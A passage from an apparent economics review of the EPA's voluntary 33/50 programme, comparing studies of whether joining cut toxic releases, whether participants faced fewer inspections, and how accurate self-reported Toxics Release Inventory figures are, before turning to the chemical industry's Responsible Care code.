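where φ is the height of the normal curve, and both φ and Φ are taken at γ·wᵢ. A company that joined although its observable features made this unlikely gets a large Mᵢ, because something unobserved must have pushed it in.

The other remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects whether companies join but is otherwise unrelated to their releases. Suppose 60% of companies invited early joined, and the whole early group's releases fell by 45%. Among otherwise similar companies invited late, 20% joined and releases fell by 41%. If the timing of the invitation affected releases only through joining, the extra 40 percentage points of participation produced the extra 4 points of reduction, so joining reduced releases by an additional 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10 points.

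Several 33/50 studies use the invitation date in this way, but it is far from ideal. The EPA wrote to the heaviest polluters first, so early and late invitees differed in other ways. The letter may also have prompted some chief executives to cut releases without joining, as EPA officials believed. A lottery for invitations would have solved both problems, at least for measuring the effect of the invitation itself, but the EPA did not hold one.

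### Studies of whole companies

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, made the earliest of these estimates, using data on chemical firms from 1989 to 1993. After correcting for selection, they found that joining significantly reduced toxic releases. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, report that the estimated reduction was less than 19% and point out that the equation had no year effects. This omission is serious because releases were falling almost everywhere and firms were recorded as participants only after the programme started, so some of the general decline counts as an effect of joining.

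Vidovic and Neha Khanna repeated the analysis in 2007 for a wider set of industries over 1991 to 1995. When they controlled for year effects and the emission cuts each firm had made between 1988 and 1990, they no longer found an effect from participation.

Innes and Sam also included year effects but found a larger effect than Khanna and Damon did. They followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995 and measured toxicity-weighted releases, multiplying the weight of each chemical released by a measure of its harmfulness and adding up the results. They controlled for employment, research spending, number of plants, earlier inspections, state liability law and local membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. They estimated that joining reduced participants' releases by an amount equal to 45% of those firms' 1990 average. Most of the reduction came in 1992, the first full year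 of the programme.

This estimate may be too large, because the equation measures releases in toxicity-weighted pounds rather than percentages, and each year effect takes the same number of pounds off every firm. Participants were much bigger polluters, with average weighted releases of 0.90 million pounds in 1990 against 0.12 million for non-participants. If every firm had cut its releases by 34%, as the non-participants in the sample did overall between 1991 and 1995, participants would have cut about 0.27 million pounds more than non-participants simply because they started higher. That is roughly two thirds of the estimated effect of 0.41 million. The other controls may remove some of this distortion, but none of the alternative versions that Innes and Sam list uses logarithms, which would have dealt with it directly.

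Correcting for selection makes the estimated effect bigger. This is unexpected because joiners are usually suspected of being firms that would have cut their releases anyway, and correcting for that should shrink the effect. Here the coefficient on Mᵢ is positive, which in the model means that joiners would have released more than their observable features suggest. That could be right, but a good part of the estimate depends on how well the participation equation describes the unobserved reasons for joining.

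The sample is also unusual. It consists of firms with financial data in Compustat, a database of mostly large, publicly traded companies. Among them, future participants had cut their weighted releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, and the others by 35.5%. In the EPA's totals for all companies, measured in pounds, future participants had cut faster. An estimate for these 319 firms may not apply well to the thousands of smaller companies that the EPA also invited.

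### Studies of individual plants

The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. In a conference draft, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, Bi and Khanna (2008) matched 1,268 participating companies to 5,832 plants and found that only 1,033 of those plants had made their own commitment. If participation is defined by a plant's own commitment, a study that treats every plant of a participating company as a participant misclassifies more than four fifths of these plants.

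They studied 12,463 plants from 1991 to 1995, of which 860 were participants. Plants change their equipment slowly, so one year's releases depend on the last, and the emissions equation has to allow for this. Leaving out the year effects and some other controls, they estimated

Δyᵢₜ = ρΔyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β·Δxᵢₜ + θPᵢₜ + Δeᵢₜ

where y is the natural logarithm of releases, Δ means the change since the previous year, and ρ is the share of last year's change that carries over. Taking changes removes the constant aᵢ. Pᵢₜ stays as it is, so θ measures how much faster a plant's releases fall in each year that it takes part. Their instruments included an invitation in one of the first two rounds and the plant's releases in 1988 and 1989.

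The estimate of θ was −0.35, meaning that participation lowered releases by about 30% a year relative to what they would otherwise have been (e to the power −0.35 is 0.70). When every plant of a participating company was counted as a participant, θ shrank to −0.06. That is almost exactly the average that would result if 18% of the plants had an effect of −0.35 and the rest had none. So the company's promise seems to have done little at plants that made no commitment of their own.

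The published article, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2012), reaches the same two conclusions, that releases fell significantly faster at participating plants and that the effect is weaker with company-level data.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Over the four years from 1991 to 1995, the draft's figure compounds to a reduction of 75%, but participating plants cut their total releases by only about half. For both numbers to be right, these plants' releases would have had to nearly double without the programme, while other plants were cutting theirs by 30 to 40%. The regression weights small and large plants equally, so it need not match the totals exactly, but it can't be a good guide to how many pounds of releases the programme prevented.

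A further problem with plant-level data is that a company may well name a particular plant to the EPA because it has already approved a new process there. The instrumental variables are meant to correct for this, but they depend heavily on which companies the EPA wrote to first.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, also used plant commitments, but with a different comparison group. They compared 126 plants that had made their own commitment with 1,908 that had not, all belonging to 197 publicly owned companies that had joined the programme. They reasoned that the programme's publicity went to the parent company and benefited all its plants equally, so the study tested the effect of a pledge that brought the plant no extra reward.

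One study modelled which companies joined, then which of their plants took part, and finally the plants' releases from 1991 to 1995. The plant participation equation included three variables that the emissions equation did not: whether the parent company was among the first invited, how much the plant's releases had changed between 1988 and 1990, and the plant's share of its parent's releases. The study concluded that participation was not associated with a decline in releases.

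Their numbers are less clear than that. In the three versions of the main model, the coefficient on participation is −0.56, −0.54 and −0.84, which correspond to releases 43%, 41% and 57% lower. The third is statistically significant at the 5% level. The other two are not, mainly because they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from a 75% reduction to a 29% increase, which rules out neither a modest reduction nor a large one. The estimates are probably imprecise because the three variables hardly predicted which plants joined. Only the plant's share of its parent's releases was a statistically significant predictor, and only at the 10% level.

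The comparison group is also a problem, because its 1,908 plants belonged to companies that had promised to cut releases. Vidovic and Khanna explain that a company that joined without naming any plant would still have to reduce its plants' combined releases. If it did, the comparison plants were partly under the programme too. The study therefore tests whether a plant's own commitment added anything to its parent company's.

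They also tried a sample of 8,583 plants that included those of companies outside the programme. The coefficients were again negative and too imprecise to be significant, and the model failed a standard test for leftover patterns in the errors. But when they applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, they got a positive coefficient, significant at the 10% level, which would mean that participation raised releases. Both teams got their list of participating plants from the same firm, Hampshire Research. Two careful teams got opposite signs from much the same records, so the answer depends a lot on small choices about matching plants to companies and handling missing years.

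Shanti Gamper-Rabindran's 2006 study falls between the two camps. It compared each plant's releases before and after the programme, leaving out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and weighting the rest by toxicity. It found no fall in health-weighted releases in several key industries, but Bi and Khanna note that it did find significant reductions in some industries and for some release routes, such as air or water. Gamper-Rabindran had no records of which plants had joined and had to count every plant of a participating company. Including plants that had not taken part may have hidden an effect.

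### The results side by side

*Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) offers an explanation for the conflict. It assumes that joining earns a plant goodwill from regulators and the public, which reduces the pressure to cut pollution. But joining also attracts scrutiny, and the risk of being accused of greenwashing (claiming to be greener than it is) grows quickly with the plant's releases. If those releases are above some threshold, the scrutiny outweighs the goodwill, and the plant releases less than it would have outside the programme. Below the threshold, the goodwill outweighs the scrutiny, and the plant releases more.

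Neha Khanna's later work first compared plants that joined in 1991 with all non-participants. Participants whose pollution was above the threshold released 55% less than they would have done otherwise, and those below it released 113% more. A study could therefore find no effect if its sample had many small polluters, or a large effect if it had mostly big ones. This is plausible, but the evidence that small polluters were free riding is fragile. When the sample also included plants that joined later, participants below the threshold had reduced their releases too, though by much less than the others. Even this work finds an effect on average, with reductions of 25% in the first sample and 43% in the second when the threshold is ignored.

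| Study | Sample and period | Who counts as a participant | Estimated effect of joining on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical firms, 1989–93 | Company | Reduction of less than 19%; no year effects |
| Gamper-Rabindran (2006) | Plants, before and after | Every plant of a joining company | Mixed; no fall in several key industries (15 chemicals, toxicity-weighted) |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2007) | Firms in several industries, 1991–95 | Company | None, after allowing for year effects and earlier cuts |
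| Innes and Sam | 319 manufacturing firms, 1989–95 | Company | Reduction of 45% of the 1990 average (toxicity-weighted) |
| Bi and Khanna, 2008 draft | 12,463 plants, 1991–95 | Plant with its own commitment | About 30% lower a year; about 6% a year if every plant of a joining company counts |
| Vidovic and Khanna, plant study | 2,034 plants of 197 joining companies, 1991–95 | Plant with its own commitment | 41% to 57% lower; significant in one version of three |
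| Zhang and Khanna | Plants, 1991 joiners against non-participants | Plant | 25% lower on average |

### How far each side's case holds

The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, one of the usual explanations for the disagreement, matters less than one might expect. It could easily have produced a false effect, because participating plants released about twice as much of these chemicals on average. But when Bi and Khanna estimated the effect separately for ozone-depleting chemicals and the other 15, it was −0.29 for the ozone-depleting ones and −0.30 for the rest. Non-participants also had to give up the ozone-depleting chemicals, so participants had little extra to do.

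Toxicity weighting matters in principle because a plant can replace a large amount of a mild solvent with a small amount of something much more toxic, so that the pounds it releases fall while the danger rises. But Innes and Sam got much the same results with weighted and unweighted releases, and so did Vidovic and Khanna, though one pair found an effect and the other did not. Weighting may still explain some of Gamper-Rabindran's results, which come from different industries and methods.

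Estimates of the programme's effect depend on the choice of comparison group, the treatment of earlier trends and the definition of a participant. Bi and Khanna considered using the cuts in releases from 1988 to 1990 as an instrument for participation. They rejected it because their tests showed that these cuts were related to changes in releases after 1990 by some route other than joining. Vidovic and Khanna used the same variable as an instrument. If plants that were already cutting releases tended to continue, part of the apparent effect of participation is a continuation of the earlier trend. Bi and Khanna report that adding the earlier cuts as a control did not change their conclusion, which supports it but does not settle the matter.

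Spillovers, by contrast, can make these comparisons understate the programme's effect. Zhou and colleagues argued in 2020 that participants developed cleaner techniques, which non-participants then copied. Zhang and Khanna report that allowing for this copying gave a larger effect than earlier studies had found. But a spillover looks very much like a general trend, so whether the non-participants' progress counts for or against the programme depends on an assumption about why they improved.

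The sceptics are right that Khanna and Damon's original result was weak evidence, and that the EPA had no good basis for crediting its programme with most of the fall. But they have not shown that the programme did nothing. Their best-known "no effect" result is compatible with a large effect, and its point estimates are about as large as those in the studies that found an effect.

The evidence favours the supporters on the direction of the effect, since most of the estimates that allow for year effects are negative, but the sizes they report are hard to believe. Vidovic and Khanna report that, across all the participating companies in the EPA's data, the 1,060 plants with their own commitment cut releases by 52% between 1991 and 1995, while the 5,751 other plants cut them by 40%. On this crude comparison, the committed plants would have released about a quarter more in 1995 than they did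 if they had only matched the others' percentage cut. The true effect is smaller than this gap suggests if companies named plants where they already planned cuts, and larger if the parent company's pledge also led the other plants to cut releases. A modest effect at the plants that made specific commitments seems the most reasonable reading, but no study has firmly established it.

### Fewer inspections for companies that joined

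The EPA had said it would neither go easier on participants nor scrutinize non-participants more closely. Innes and Sam tested this using records of Clean Air Act inspections and enforcement actions at 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995.

An enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 raised a firm's probability of joining the 33/50 programme by about 12 percentage points. This is consistent with managers hoping for gentler treatment from regulators, though they may also have wanted to repair the firm's reputation.

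Regulators did treat participants more gently after they joined. The figures below show how often a plant had at least one inspection or enforcement action in a year.

| Share of plant-years | 1989–91 | 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection, participants | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Inspection, non-participants | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action, participants | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Enforcement action, non-participants | 6.1% | 10.6% |

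Inspectors pay more attention to big plants, dirty plants and plants that have broken the rules before, so Innes and Sam controlled for these, as well as for local air quality and state spending on clean air. They estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced the number of inspections at a participant's plants by 37% and the probability of an enforcement action by 44%. A second model, of whether a plant was inspected at all, gave a reduction of 26%.

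This is reasonably good evidence that participants got some relief, but not that the EPA offered it. State and federal agencies both carried out the inspections, and officials with too many plants to visit might simply have trusted the companies that had signed up. The reduction in enforcement actions is also significant in 1992 and 1995 but not in the two years between.

Chance could also explain part of the result. Participants had been inspected unusually often before they joined, and unusually high numbers tend to fall back towards normal. The model allows for differences between plants, but only on the assumption that they are random and unrelated to the other variables, so it does not fully rule this out. And the raw average number of inspections per plant rose by the same small amount in both groups. Innes and Sam attribute this to a general increase in inspections of large firms,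 which would have raised participants' numbers more if they had not joined.

Some participants paid high fines under the Toxic Substances Control Act, but the size of a few penalties does not show how often inspectors came. The fines are therefore consistent with the evidence that regulators moved their attention from participants to non-participants. Zhang and Khanna cite a 2018 study by Li and Khanna as further evidence of this shift.

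If so, 33/50 offered some reward for joining, though Vidovic and Khanna took it to offer none. Relief from inspections could also distort the comparison of releases, since non-participants under closer watch might have cut more than they otherwise would. The distortion is probably small, because earlier inspections had no significant effect on a firm's releases of the 17 chemicals in Innes and Sam's emissions equation. Innes and Sam consider the arrangement sensible because regulators save money on companies that are cleaning up and spend it on the others. That reasoning holds only if joining is a reliable sign that a company is cleaning up, and Zhang and Khanna's free riders would have deserved more inspections.

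### Recycling, prevention and the years after 1995

Gamper-Rabindran also found that participants in some industries sent more of the targeted chemicals to recyclers. Because 33/50 did not count these shipments, a plant could meet its goal by sending a solvent away for recovery rather than disposal. Recovery is often better than disposal, but the chemical is still in use, and some of it may escape at the recycler's site. Nationally, though, treatment grew much more than recycling.

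The evidence on prevention is more favourable to the programme than the national totals were. In *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* (2017), Madhu Khanna and Bi found that participants were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution at its source. Participants that adopted such practices cut their releases of the targeted chemicals by 52% compared with plants that neither joined nor adopted any. The 52% combines the effects of joining and of prevention. In their earlier draft, each new practice for the 15 chemicals that do not deplete ozone was associated with about 5.6% lower releases.

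Joining may also have changed how companies managed pollution. *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work?* (Sam, Innes and Khanna) examined total quality environmental management, a system in which a firm treats pollution as a defect to track and remove. Participants were more likely to adopt it, and adopting it reduced releases further. A pledge could have lasting effects in this way, though a firm that already planned to overhaul its management might equally have joined 33/50 as part of that plan.

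In a 2017 study of about 12,000 plants, McGuire, Hoang and Prakash examined how participants cut their pollution. Participants adopted more source reduction practices than non-participants, both during the programme and after it ended, but the difference faded with time. The study counted a small change in housekeeping and a redesigned production line as one practice each, so it shows that participants were more active but not how much pollution they prevented.

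There is some evidence of a lasting effect on releases themselves. According to Bi and Khanna, an earlier version of Innes and Sam's study also covered 1996 to 1998 and found significantly lower releases among participants in those years. Participants and non-participants cut releases by about the same percentage in 1996, so participants seem to have kept whatever lead they had without adding to it. The doubts about the size of Innes and Sam's main estimate also apply to this finding.

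The only negative long-run finding concerns invention. Carrión-Flores, Innes and Sam (2013) found that manufacturing industries with higher participation rates had fewer successful environmental patent applications some years after the programme ended. Companies rushing to meet a 1995 deadline had good reason to buy existing equipment, and less reason afterwards to pay for research into something better. But the industries with high participation may also have had less left to invent because known methods already worked well.

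## Checks on whether the reported releases were accurate

The plants produced the figures behind all of these comparisons, and the law let them estimate. The EPA's claim of a 50% cut and economists' estimates of what joining achieved both depend on those figures being roughly right. Since the late 1980s, government surveyors and academics have tested the figures by visiting plants, comparing the reports with outside measurements, looking for odd patterns in the digits and asking plants why their numbers had changed. These checks suggest that the national totals are fairly accurate but the figures for single plants are not.

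### Site visits

The EPA sent surveyors to samples of plants to check the reports for 1987, 1988 and several years in the mid-1990s. The EPA's *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes the surveys as voluntary and confidential. Confidentiality probably made plants more open about their mistakes, but because the surveys were voluntary, a plant with something to hide could decline to take part.

Najafi, Hollar and colleagues (1993) describe visits of this kind in *Toxic Release Inventory Data Verification*, a survey for the state of North Carolina. They telephoned 168 plants that made textiles, wood furniture or coatings, then visited 25 that had agreed to take part. They walked through each plant from where raw materials arrived to where products were packaged, noting where chemicals could escape, including easily forgotten places such as holding ponds and loading areas. Then they reviewed the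 plant's reports for 1987 to 1990, along with the calculations and inventory records behind them.

A visitor can find an omitted chemical or an arithmetic error this way, but cannot determine how much vapour left the building. The EPA's surveyors had the same limitation. According to EPA's *Data Quality Program*, an account from 1996, the early audits examined how well plants had used the available data and estimation methods, and did not confirm the results by monitoring. An "error" in these surveys is therefore a difference between the plant's estimate and the surveyor's.

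For 1987 the EPA audited 156 plants and found that their combined reported releases were about 2% too low. The individual estimates were much less accurate. More than three quarters of the non-zero ones were within a factor of two of the auditors' best estimate, but about 15% were off by a factor of ten or more. For 1988, the 33/50 baseline year, auditors visited 90 plants in the chemical, oil refining and metal industries and arrived at roughly the same total as the plants had reported. This audit gives no sign that companies inflated the baseline, and they had little reason to, since the programme did not exist when they filed their 1988 figures.

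The total can be accurate even though so many of its parts are wrong, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out and the worst errors tend to occur where a plant releases only a small part of what it handles. Suppose a plant buys 1,000,000 pounds of solvent, ships 990,000 pounds in its products and assumes that the rest evaporated. If its purchase records are 1% too high, it will report 20,000 pounds instead of 10,000. If they are 1% too low, it will report nothing. EPA says that estimates using monitoring data are within about 20% of the true figure if the sampling was good. Estimates of unmonitored leaks into the air can be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

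Before estimating its releases, a plant has to work out whether it handles enough of a chemical to need a form. Surveyors redid this step too. *Threshold Determinations*, a chapter of the EPA's report on the 1994 and 1995 data, reports that plants made the right decision for over 90% of the chemicals they used. The mistakes were split almost evenly between missing forms and unnecessary ones.

That success rate slightly overstates how well plants reported, because most of the chemicals were below the threshold and correctly not filing a form counted as a success. The last column below, calculated from the survey's rounded percentages, shows the share of required forms that plants did not file.

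| Industry and reporting year | Wrong decisions, share of chemicals | Missing forms, share of forms due |
|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing, 1987 | 7% | 8% |
| Chemicals and oil refining, 1988 | 7% | 5% |
| Metal products, machinery and electronics, 1988 | 4% | 3% |
| Furniture, 1994 | 2% | 3% |
| Inorganic chemicals, 1994 | 16% | 16% |
| Paint, 1994 | 7% | 16% |
| Rubber and plastics, 1994 | 2% | 8% |
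| Paper, 1995 | 2% | 0% |
| Organic chemicals, 1995 | 12% | 1% |

The samples were small (the surveyors found only 18 missing forms across 1994 and 1995), so the differences between industries are rough. The share of releases missing from the totals was probably smaller than the share of forms missing. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) cites a 1996 study by Brehm and Hamilton of a Minnesota campaign to find companies that had not reported. The campaign found many, but they tended to be smaller polluters, and adding them hardly changed the totals.

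Most of the mistakes the EPA's surveyors describe look innocent. A paint maker reported its xylene without noticing that the commercial grade contained 15% ethylbenzene. A plastics manufacturer's consultant filed forms for the same chemicals every year, and so missed toluene, one of the 17 chemicals in 33/50, when the plant began using more of it in 1995. Some plants over-reported out of caution. One kept filing for xylene after its use had dropped below the reporting threshold, because it feared that stopping might trigger an audit.

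### Comparisons with outside measurements

Air monitors allow a check that does not depend on a plant's own records. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the measured concentrations did not always show similar drops.

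Monitor readings and reported releases can differ even if every plant reports correctly. A monitor measures a chemical from all sources, whereas the inventory leaves out cars, trucks and most other non-industrial sources, according to EPA's *1998 Toxics Release Inventory Data Release*. If a factory contributes 40% of the toluene at a monitor and traffic contributes the rest, halving the factory's releases lowers the reading by only 20%. The mismatch is a reason to distrust some of the reported drops, but it doesn't show how much of them was false.

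Other outside comparisons have found both over-reporting and under-reporting. AMSA, an association of sewage agencies, compared the TRI with the agencies' monitoring data on what factories send into their pipes. It found that factories were reporting releases of acids they had used to neutralise wastewater, for which the correct figure could be zero. A 2007 study by Koehler and Spengler, cited by Currie and Schmieder, found systematic under-reporting in the aluminium industry.

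Currie and Schmieder's own results, from a study of health, are an indirect check on the trend. They matched birth records with the air releases that plants reported in each US county between 1988 and 1999. On average, babies were lighter and born slightly earlier after years in which plants in their county had reported more releases. The link was stronger for chemicals known to harm fetal development than for others, and stronger for leaks than for smokestack emissions, which travel further before they reach anyone.

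Invented figures would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The toluene result is especially relevant to 33/50. Reported releases in the sample fell from about 340 pounds per square mile to 75, and Currie and Schmieder estimate that this drop accounts for 3.2% of the decline in infant mortality in those counties. Other changes in the same places at the same time could explain part of the link, and their estimates for lead were noisy. The method also can't detect a constant bias. If every plant had reported half of its true releases, changes in the reports would still have correlated with changes in newborns' health.

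### Digit tests

Where nobody has measured anything, researchers can still look at the numbers themselves. In many large collections of figures, the first digit is 1 far more often than 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of figures start with 1, 17.6% with 2, 7.9% with 5 and 4.6% with 9. Low first digits are more common because a quantity that shrinks at a steady percentage rate spends longer on them. Releases have to halve to get from 2,000 pounds to 1,000, and the first digit is 1 for nearly all that time. They have to fall by only 10% to get from 1,000 to 900, so the first digit is 9 for a much shorter time. The law works best for figures that span several orders of magnitude, as toxic releases do.

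If 1,000 plants report their releases of a chemical, about 301 of the figures should begin with 1 and about 79 with 5. If 150 begin with 5, many people may have guessed a round number such as 500 or 5,000.

De Marchi and Hamilton expected a chemical's reports to follow Benford's law only if the first digits of its monitored concentrations also became steadily rarer from 1 to 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid failed this test, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not accurately estimating their air emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals. Of the two, only lead was among the 17 chemicals in 33/50. Currie and Schmieder describe the result as under-reporting, but the test alone cannot show whether the figures were too low or too high.

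Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law to compare plants' lead reports before and after a 2001 EPA rule, and found that the reports became significantly more accurate. This surprised them, because plants had to do more to cut their lead emissions after the rule, while the threat of audits and expected penalties apparently declined. They suggest that plants may have reported more accurately because of organisational investments made to meet specific requirements of the rule, and because the public was becoming more aware of the risks of lead. However, the rule also lowered the quantity of lead at which a plant had to report, so some of the change in digits might come from plants that were newly required to report.

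*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) covers the total releases of 7,684 sites and reports no sign of widespread errors or manipulation. The share of totals starting with each digit differed from the share expected under Benford's law by about a third of a percentage point on average. This does not contradict the results for lead, because bad figures for one chemical could easily go undetected in a site's total for all chemicals.

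Passing such a test is weak evidence of accuracy. If every plant halved its true figure before reporting it, the digits would follow Benford's law as closely as before, because the law holds at any scale. A plant that leaves out a leaking valve every year will not change the pattern of digits either. Failing is more informative, but honest rounding can also produce too many fives, and a failed test does not distinguish lying from carelessness. *Validity and Self-Reported Data*, a book chapter that proposes wider use of Benford's law, counts both as "misreporting".

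### Reductions that exist only on paper

A plant's reported releases can fall because it has changed its process or treats its waste better. They can also fall because the plant is producing less, which is a real reduction but may not last, or because it now calculates or reports its releases differently, which doesn't change the amount released.

Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, tried to separate these causes using a telephone survey by the Hampshire Research Institute. According to Currie and Schmieder, the survey covered plants whose reported releases had changed a lot in the inventory's early years, and changes in operations and production levels explained over 90% of the reductions. That leaves less than 10% for paper changes. The staff who answered may have preferred to credit a new process rather than a new way of estimating releases, so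 the true share of paper changes could be higher, but it would have to be much higher to account for most of the decline.

The 90% includes reductions caused by lower production, so not all of it can count as cleaning up. Graham and Miller give an example from the paper industry. Three mills cut their methanol discharges by more than 10 million pounds after 1988, which was 40% of the national reduction in releases to surface water. One had closed, one was running below capacity because demand was weak, and one had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the EPA. All three reductions were real, but only the third came from better pollution control, and it was not voluntary.

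Reported releases can change when actual releases don't, for example because a plant changes how it estimates them. Suppose a plant uses 500,000 pounds of solvent a year and has always assumed that 2% escapes. It then measures the leaks and finds that the figure is 1%. Its reported releases fall from 10,000 pounds to 5,000, and unless it also corrects its old forms, the inventory shows a 50% cut. The forms record whether an estimate came from monitoring, from a calculation of what went in and out, or from a published emission factor, and EPA's *TRI Data Quality Program Information* notes that anyone searching the database can see this. A change of method in the same year as a big drop is therefore a warning that the drop may not be real.

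The reporting threshold creates another kind of paper reduction. A plant that uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 9,000 must file a form. If it uses 9,800 pounds the next year and releases 8,400, it doesn't have to file, so the inventory total falls by 9,000 pounds even though the plant's releases fell by only 600.

Changes in the reporting rules can have much larger effects. The switch from ammonium sulfate to ammonia cut releases by about 400 million pounds on paper. The EPA also stopped requiring reports on acetone, began counting only 10% of ammonia dissolved in water, and limited reports on sulfuric acid to the airborne form. None of these chemicals was among the programme's 17 target chemicals, so such changes can distort only comparisons between the 17 and the rest of the inventory.

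### The EPA's desk checks

The EPA also reviews the forms without visiting the plants. During the 33/50 years it sent notices to plants whose forms had missing or invalid entries. But it issued no notices of technical errors for the 1991 and 1992 reports, the programme's first two. The EPA blames budget cuts and the lack of a final rule on the new pollution prevention questions.

The present system is more thorough. Since 2013, plants have had to file through online software that prompts them to check suspicious entries. Right after the July deadline, the agency contacts the plants with the largest releases, the largest changes since the previous year, or the highest scores in a model of health risk. It checks the reports again the following spring for anomalies such as a large stock of a volatile chemical with little or no release to the air. The agency also contacts plants that filed the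 year before and then stopped, which should catch some that wrongly concluded they had dropped below the reporting threshold.

In the spring, staff also compare the forms with what plants have reported to other programmes. Factories that discharge into rivers submit regular reports under their water permits, and shipments of hazardous waste have electronic records that name the sender and the recipient. EPA's *TRI Connections* (2025) reports that the two rounds of checks on the 2023 data found almost 2,000 possible problems, about 40% of them through these comparisons. In response, plants submitted about 1,000 corrections or late reports and withdrew about 50 forms.

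Checks like these are good at finding entries that cannot be right. In the 1998 data, 351 plants reported metals as "treated", although no treatment destroys a metal. EPA reports that it moved 7.3 million pounds to the disposal column as a result. Officials can also confirm by telephone that a strange figure is correct. Graham and Miller recount that when plants began sending far more metal to landfills in the mid-1990s, officials rang some of them and learned that a big recycler had raised its prices.

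A wrong figure that looks normal will pass these checks. If a plant underestimates its leaks by 80% and adjusts the figure each year in line with production, its reports will show no sudden jumps or suspicious repeats. They will also match its reports to other programmes if it uses the same estimate for all of them. Only a measurement at the plant would expose the error. The agency also compares air releases in the TRI with the National Emissions Inventory, another federal database, but the two are not fully independent. States and the agency itself use TRI data in compiling the inventory, according to an EPA (2019) study of the differences between them.

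### The effect on the 33/50 results

A trend can be right even if all the figures in it are wrong. Let k be the share of their true releases that plants report. Then

reported 1995 ÷ reported 1990 = (true 1995 ÷ true 1990) × (k in 1995 ÷ k in 1990).

The reported percentage fall is wrong only if the share of releases that plants report changes between the two years. If plants reported 70% of their releases in both years, the percentage fall would be correct, but the reported amounts would still be 30% too low, which matters to people living near the plants.

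Reported releases of the 17 chemicals fell 47% from 1990 to 1995. If actual releases had not changed, plants would have had to go from reporting all of their releases to reporting just over half, and an error that large would probably have shown up in the interviews. A smaller error is quite possible. If a tenth of the reported reduction existed only on paper, which is about the most that Natan and Miller's figure allows, the true fall would be about 42%. Inaccurate reporting therefore casts little doubt on whether releases fell and some doubt on how much, though less than the choice of baseline year does.

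The comparison between participants and non-participants is more fragile, because it would be biased if participants' reporting changed in a way that other companies' did not. If a plant overstates or understates its releases by the same proportion every year, the error does not bias studies that use the logarithm of releases and compare each plant with itself, as Bi and Khanna did. A shift in reporting that affects every plant equally does not bias them either, since the year effects absorb it.

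Joining the programme may have lowered the figures that participants reported, even if nobody lied. Participants had promised to cut their releases, so their engineers had a motive to look for old estimates that were too high and less motive to look for ones that were too low. None of the audit results above separates participants from non-participants, so there is no direct evidence on whether this happened.

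After 1990, participants cut their reported releases by 54.6% and the other companies cut theirs by 35.8%. Changes in k could explain the whole difference only if participants' k fell by about 29% relative to the others', which seems unlikely. But the gap was smaller within participating companies, where plants that made their own commitments cut by 52% and other plants by 40%. If the committed plants' k fell by 10% relative to the other plants', their true cut would be about 47%, and almost half of that gap would disappear. The better studies suggest that the programme had a modest effect, and errors of this size could hide that effect or make one appear where there was none.

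The way the EPA recruited companies could also have made participants' reductions look larger than they were. It wrote first to the companies with the largest reported releases, and some of them must have been on the list partly because they had overestimated. These companies were also much more likely to join than the rest. A plant that reported ten times its true releases in 1988 and later reported them correctly, without revising its 1988 form, would appear to have cut them by 90%. But many of these corrections may have happened before 1991, in which case they contributed to the future participants' early lead rather than to the apparent effect of joining.

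## Results from other voluntary environmental schemes

33/50 probably had a modest effect, but a single programme is weak evidence about voluntary pledges in general. Other schemes from the same period had a different sponsor, a different source of data or a stronger threat behind them, and economists have tested several using similar methods.

### Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own code

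The main trade association of the American chemical industry, now the American Chemistry Council, launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care in October 1989. The industry badly needed a better reputation after the Bhopal disaster. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of the public that viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one careless firm could damage the reputation of all the others.

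Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 practices for managing a company's work without specifying the results it should achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste and releases, for example, but it chose the amount, and King and Lenox point out that a scheme to save office paper could have qualified. Each year the chief executive signed a self-assessment of the company's progress and sent it to the association, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

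A voluntary environmental code could fail if heavy polluters joined to hide among cleaner companies, or if members adopted it without changing their practices. It could also work without penalties, because executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers and engineers at different companies can share techniques.

King and Lenox tested this with the TRI reports of 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry in each year, they then estimated the releases to expect from a plant of a given size:

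expected releases = α + β₁·size + β₂·size²

Size is the number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are the values that best fit the data for that branch and year. A plant that released more than expected got a poor score, and a plant counted as improving if its score got better from one year to the next.

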